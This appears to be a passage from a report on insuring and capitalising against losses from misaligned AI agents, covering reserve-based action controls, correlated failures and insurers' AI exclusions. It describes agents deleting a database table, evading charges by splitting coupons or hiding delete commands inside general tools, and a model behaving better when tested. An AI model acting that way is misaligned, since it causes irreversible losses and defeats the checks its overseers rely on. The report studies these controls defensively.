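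Poor risk estimates did far more damage. In the worst case, the underwriter mistook every job that would fail for a safe one and so charged nothing. Customers took out cover for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter lost $67,483. An underwriter that wins customers quickly may be underpricing the risk. Hua and colleagues conclude that estimating risk is the main obstacle to their standard, and that handling the payments is easier.

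The simulated jobs also failed independently of one another. The average job involved about $112, so without collateral, even the underwriter's best final balance of $9,431 would cover the total loss of only about 84 average jobs. If the agents shared a model, one flaw in it could cause more failures than that in a day.

### Charging each action against a reserve

*Insuring Every Action* (Hao-Hsuan Chen, 2026) proposes a control that applies to individual actions. The company sets a reserve, and software between the agent and its tools charges each risky action against it. If the remaining reserve cannot cover the charge, the software substitutes a safer action. The agent never holds the passwords, so it can only propose actions.

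Chen sorts actions into seven classes, three of which carry no charge.

| Class | Example | What happens if the reserve is too small |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | View an order | No charge, so it runs anyway |
| Additive write | Save an internal note | No charge, so it runs anyway |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon below a fixed cap | No charge, so it runs anyway |
| Modifying write | Change an address | The software shows the change without making it |
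| Destructive | Delete a database table | The software records the proposal |
| Large payment | Issue a refund above the cap | The software drafts it for a person to approve |
| External commitment | Email a customer | The software refers it to a person |

The charge is a cautious estimate of how much more the action could cost than its safer substitute. The reserve falls by that amount even if no loss follows. The cap on small payments stays fixed no matter how large the reserve is, so a company with a large reserve cannot reclassify big refunds as harmless.

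If each action has at most a small chance of causing a loss larger than its charge, the chance that total losses ever exceed total charges is at most the sum of those small chances. To keep that sum at 5% over 100 actions, each action may have a 0.05% chance. This holds even if the actions fail together, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The charges are the weak point, because it is impossible to tell from records of well-behaved agents how high the charges must be for a misaligned one.

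Chen measured the reserve needed in each of four settings before the software released half of the agents' authority, weighting each action by how much it could do.

| Setting | Source of the actions | Reserve needed |
|---|---|---|
| Customer refunds | Five simulated scenarios | 289 |
| Online retail | 30 published agent records | 576 |
| Airline bookings | 30 published agent records | 1,014 |
| Database maintenance | 360 replayed agent runs | 6,457 |

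The database setting requires a reserve 22 times as large as the refund setting. One passage puts the database figure above 8,000, the largest reserve tested, but the software released up to 55% of authority within that range, which fits the lower figure used for this ratio. Chen attributes the difference between settings to how hard the worst actions are to reverse. Table deletion alone requires a reserve of about 6,400, while a cap limits refunds. The amounts also depend on the loss model chosen for each setting, and Chen does not present them as estimates for whole industries.

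Increasing the reserve can suddenly allow a serious loss. With a reserve of 6,250, no agent in the database runs could delete a table, and the average loss was $227. At 6,500, agents deleted a table in 53% of runs, and the average loss rose to $947, about the same as with no control. Unlike bank capital, which helps a bank survive losses, a larger reserve here lets the agent cause them, so a company should not treat a large reserve as a sign of safety.

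### The live test and two loopholes

Chen also let three models, GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5.4 mini, work on a real database. One task could lead them to delete a table that only appeared unused, at a cost of $1,350. The other involved deleting old rows, at a cost of $700. Each model attempted each task five times under each version of the controls.

With a reserve of 500, the software prevented the whole loss in all 30 runs, which was almost inevitable because the harmful actions cost far more than 500. With a reserve of 6,500, both GPT models deleted the table in all five runs, but DeepSeek did so in only two because it never proposed the deletion in the other three.

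The models also reacted differently to a refusal. On the table task, GPT-5.4 mini proposed an average of two more charged actions after its first refusal, and GPT-4.1 mini proposed one. On the other task, GPT-4.1 mini proposed 2.4 and GPT-5.4 mini proposed 1.2. Five runs per task are too few to rank the models, but the results suggest that an insurer should ask which model a customer uses and for what task.

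Chen also looked for loopholes. A $500 refund required a reserve of 675, so a reserve of 500 blocked it. But an agent could issue ten $50 coupons at no charge because each was within the cap, just as someone might split a payment to avoid review. Chen closed this loophole by adding up payments to the same customer and charging 1.5 times the amount above $50, which again gives 1.5 × $450 = 675. An agent could also hide a command to delete a table inside a general-purpose tool, which reduced the charge from 1,000 to 230. The revised software reads the command before setting the charge. Neither fix would help against an agent that had stolen a password and could bypass the software.

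### When one failure exhausts many reserves

Hua and colleagues price one job at a time, and Chen prices protection for one "boundary", such as a single customer's account or a single run of an agent. Neither calculates what happens if many jobs or boundaries fail for the same reason.

Suppose an underwriter covers a million jobs like Andy's in one day and collects $200,000 in premiums. If a flaw in one model caused every job to lose its $10, the underwriter would owe $9m after taking all the collateral, or 45 times its premiums.

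The illustrative company would have the same problem if it gave each of Model A's 150 agents a separate reserve, sized so that the agent's losses had a 5% chance of exceeding it. Each reserve would meet this standard whether the agents failed independently or all together. If they failed independently, about seven or eight reserves would be too small. If they all failed together, there would be a 5% chance that all 150 were too small.

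Chen's software lets several agents draw on one reserve and prevents two of them from spending the same part of it. The company could therefore put all of Model A's agents on a single reserve of $12.5m, the 25% cap set by the large-exposure rule. That would limit the total damage even if every agent misbehaved, as long as the charges were at least as large as the damage. An underwriter with many customers would still have to add up its exposure to Model A across all of them.

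### Insurers are removing AI from existing policies

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted PocketOS Software's production databases. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) opens with this incident. It is often unclear which policy covers such a loss, because many policies do not mention AI. Insurers call cover "silent" when a policy might pay but nobody considered AI when setting the premium. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and so benefits from demand for explicit cover.

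Existing policies are particularly poorly suited to misalignment. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), standard cyber policies treat AI incidents as a form of unauthorised access. But a misaligned agent might do all its damage with a password the company gave it, and an insurer could argue that the access was authorised. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes insurers revising a definition of hacking that they had spent years developing.

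Other insurers are excluding AI losses altogether. Since January 2026, American insurers that use standard forms from the data company Verisk have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover injury and damage to other people. W. R. Berkley has filed broader exclusions, including for the liability of company directors and for professional errors. Leung and colleagues, relying partly on press reports, also list filings by AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial, Frederick Mutual and Philadelphia. American regulators have approved over 80% of such forms, according to Trout and colleagues. Approval permits insurers to exclude AI, but the approval rate does not show how many policies now do so.

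In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and most customers had not checked their cover, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, said in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers were removing AI cover from policies faster than they were adding it. The Verisk form excludes losses "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that a court could read narrowly or very broadly. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over the new exclusions.

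The main reason given for the exclusions is that losses could be correlated. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times, in remarks cited by Leung and colleagues, that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one customer but could not readily price a mistake by an AI provider that affected many customers at once. Some insurers of architects and engineers instead cite research on how often AI tools invent facts. Trout and colleagues add that exclusions correct for a risk that existing premiums did not include, though they leave customers without cover.

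### The new AI policies

A small market for explicit AI cover is growing at the same time. These are some of the products that Leung and colleagues list:

| Seller | What the cover is for | Start or size |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system performing worse than its seller guaranteed | Since 2018 |
| Armilla | Model errors and agent failures | Launched in April 2025; raised to $25m in January 2026 |
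| AIUC | Agent failures, including invented facts and data leaks | Up to $50m, tied to an audit |
| Coalition | The response to a deepfake, such as a faked video of an executive | Announced in December 2025 |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | AI liability of small businesses | Launched in March 2026 |

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. In the 461 combinations where an insurer had taken a visible position, 53% were explicit cover, 28% were silent cover and 20% were exclusions. The figures come from marketing and public filings, so they overstate what insurers would pay after a legal review of the policies. Their companion study found little relation between cover and recorded incidents. Seven products covered the gradual decline of a model's accuracy, which appeared in none of the 3,054 incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most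 frequent recent threat.

The illustrative company most needs to know whether a policy would cover a flaw in Model A itself. Trout and colleagues think the most workable approach for now is to exclude losses caused by defects in the underlying model, because these could affect many customers at once. With that exclusion, the company could claim for $100,000 wasted by one badly configured purchasing agent, which it could easily afford anyway, but not for $26m lost through a flaw in Model A. It should therefore leave such a policy out of its $50m loss-absorbing capacity when it sets a limit for Model A.

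Such an exclusion may also be hard to apply. Trout and colleagues note that without detailed logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's configuration caused a loss. The company and its insurer could argue over the cause for years, and the insurance can't serve as capital if it pays only after the company has failed.

The company and its insurer could also dispute how many incidents took place. Suppose Model A's agents misbehave without touching the unused credentials. After the company has recovered half of its losses, each purchasing agent has cost it $100,000 and each coding agent $200,000, for a total of $20m. The policy pays up to $10m but leaves the first $250,000 of each incident to the company. The insurer pays $10m if this was one incident, but nothing if it was 150, because each loss is below $250,000. After the 2001 attacks on the World Trade Center,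 insurers disputed whether there had been one event or two, and billions of dollars depended on the answer. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies state in advance when several losses count as one.

### Accumulation and reinsurance

Insurers call it "accumulation" when one cause produces many claims. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for $10m each, and each company has a 0.1% chance a year of claiming the full amount. The insurer expects one $10m claim a year, so it needs an annual premium of at least $10,000 from each customer. If the claims are independent, more than five in a year would be very rare. If all 1,000 companies depend on one model and claim together, the expected cost is still $10m a year, but the insurer has a 0.1% chance each year of owing $10bn.

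Real insurers would have some diversification, though perhaps not much. Trout and colleagues report that three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80% of business use of the most general models. They say the danger is reduced because developers offer several models with different weaknesses and most software companies keep a backup from another developer. The backup helps mainly with outages.

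Insurers currently control accumulation with exclusions and low limits on each policy. A limit restricts what the insurer owes each customer but not how many customers claim at once. If 1,000 companies each had a $50m limit, the highest now available, the insurer could owe $50bn. It would also need to cap its total cover for companies that use the same model, as a bank caps its exposure to a group of connected borrowers.

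Insurers can pass on part of their risk by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. A reinsurer might agree to pay all of an insurer's losses above $100m in a year. This works well for natural disasters because a reinsurer can balance hurricanes in Florida against earthquakes in Japan. It works less well for a flaw in a model that customers in both places use, because the flaw could cause losses in both at once.

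Investors can also take on disaster risk through catastrophe bonds, which lose value if a specified event occurs, such as a storm of a certain strength. Leung and colleagues find no accepted equivalent of such an event for AI, since an outage or the withdrawal of a model may not match what customers lose. The mismatch would be especially bad with a misaligned model, because its agents could divert payments for weeks without causing the outage needed for the bond to pay out.

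### How large a loss private insurers could bear

Leung and colleagues test AI risks against six conditions that insurers traditionally look for. Losses should be random, possible to estimate, independent of one another and limited in size. The premium should be affordable, and the customer should not have caused the loss on purpose. They judge that errors such as invented facts meet all six conditions, but that the failure of a widely used model does not meet those on independence, size and affordability. They found no public product that covers such a failure across many insured companies.

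Contracts with AI providers and the use of several models are expected to develop first, followed by pools in which similar companies insure one another. Reinsurance pools, catastrophe bonds and government support would come later, probably after a large loss had shown that the problem was real.

Trout and colleagues are more optimistic. They expect individual companies to be able to buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. They think private insurers could cover catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with strain, and that governments would have to provide most of the money for larger ones. They warn that a disaster with about $100bn of direct damage could cost the American economy trillions if insurers suddenly withdrew cover, as they did for terrorism after the 2001 attacks.

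Under the 25% cap, 1,000 companies could together entrust $12.5bn to Model A, which is within this range. With 10,000 such companies, the total would be $125bn, far above it.

Trout and colleagues also want to exclude shared model failures until insurers can price them, so the two views differ mainly on how soon that will be. Trout and colleagues point out that insurers rated nuclear accidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s despite very little data, and attribute this partly to thorough inspections of the plants. For AI, they would base premiums partly on performance tests, since records of past losses go out of date quickly. But a model, unlike a power station, could recognise that it was being tested and behave better, which could earn its user a lower premium without making the model any safer.

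### Harm that money cannot undo

Nagaraj and Lee's objection that no reserve can repair some kinds of harm does not apply to every loss. If an agent loses Andy's $10 and the underwriter pays him $10, Andy has lost only time. If a purchasing agent diverts $200,000 from a small supplier, a prompt insurance payment could keep the supplier in business. For losses like these, collateral, reserves and insurance can protect the injured party as capital protects a bank's depositors.

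Other losses are only partly recoverable. After an agent deletes a database, engineers can be paid to rebuild what they can, but they cannot recover records that existed nowhere else. Damages from an insurer may matter a great deal to the family of someone who died, but they do not reverse the death. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that no institution can insure against human extinction.

Insurance may still make irreversible harm less likely. American property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire hazards, and its mark became a common condition of cover. An AI insurer could likewise refuse to cover agents that can delete a company's backups. This would work only if the insurer expected to pay for the harm, because otherwise it would have little reason to inspect the agents.

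Putting a price on an irreversible action can also make it seem acceptable. Chen writes that reversing a commitment to an outside party "cannot be priced at any budget" if the other party does not agree. Yet the software charges for such commitments and allows them when the reserve is large enough. It likewise allowed agents to delete a table once the reserve reached 6,500. The illustrative company could use a reserve for refunds and ordinary purchases, where a payout would cover the loss. It should require a person's approval for actions that no payout could reverse, however much reserve remains.
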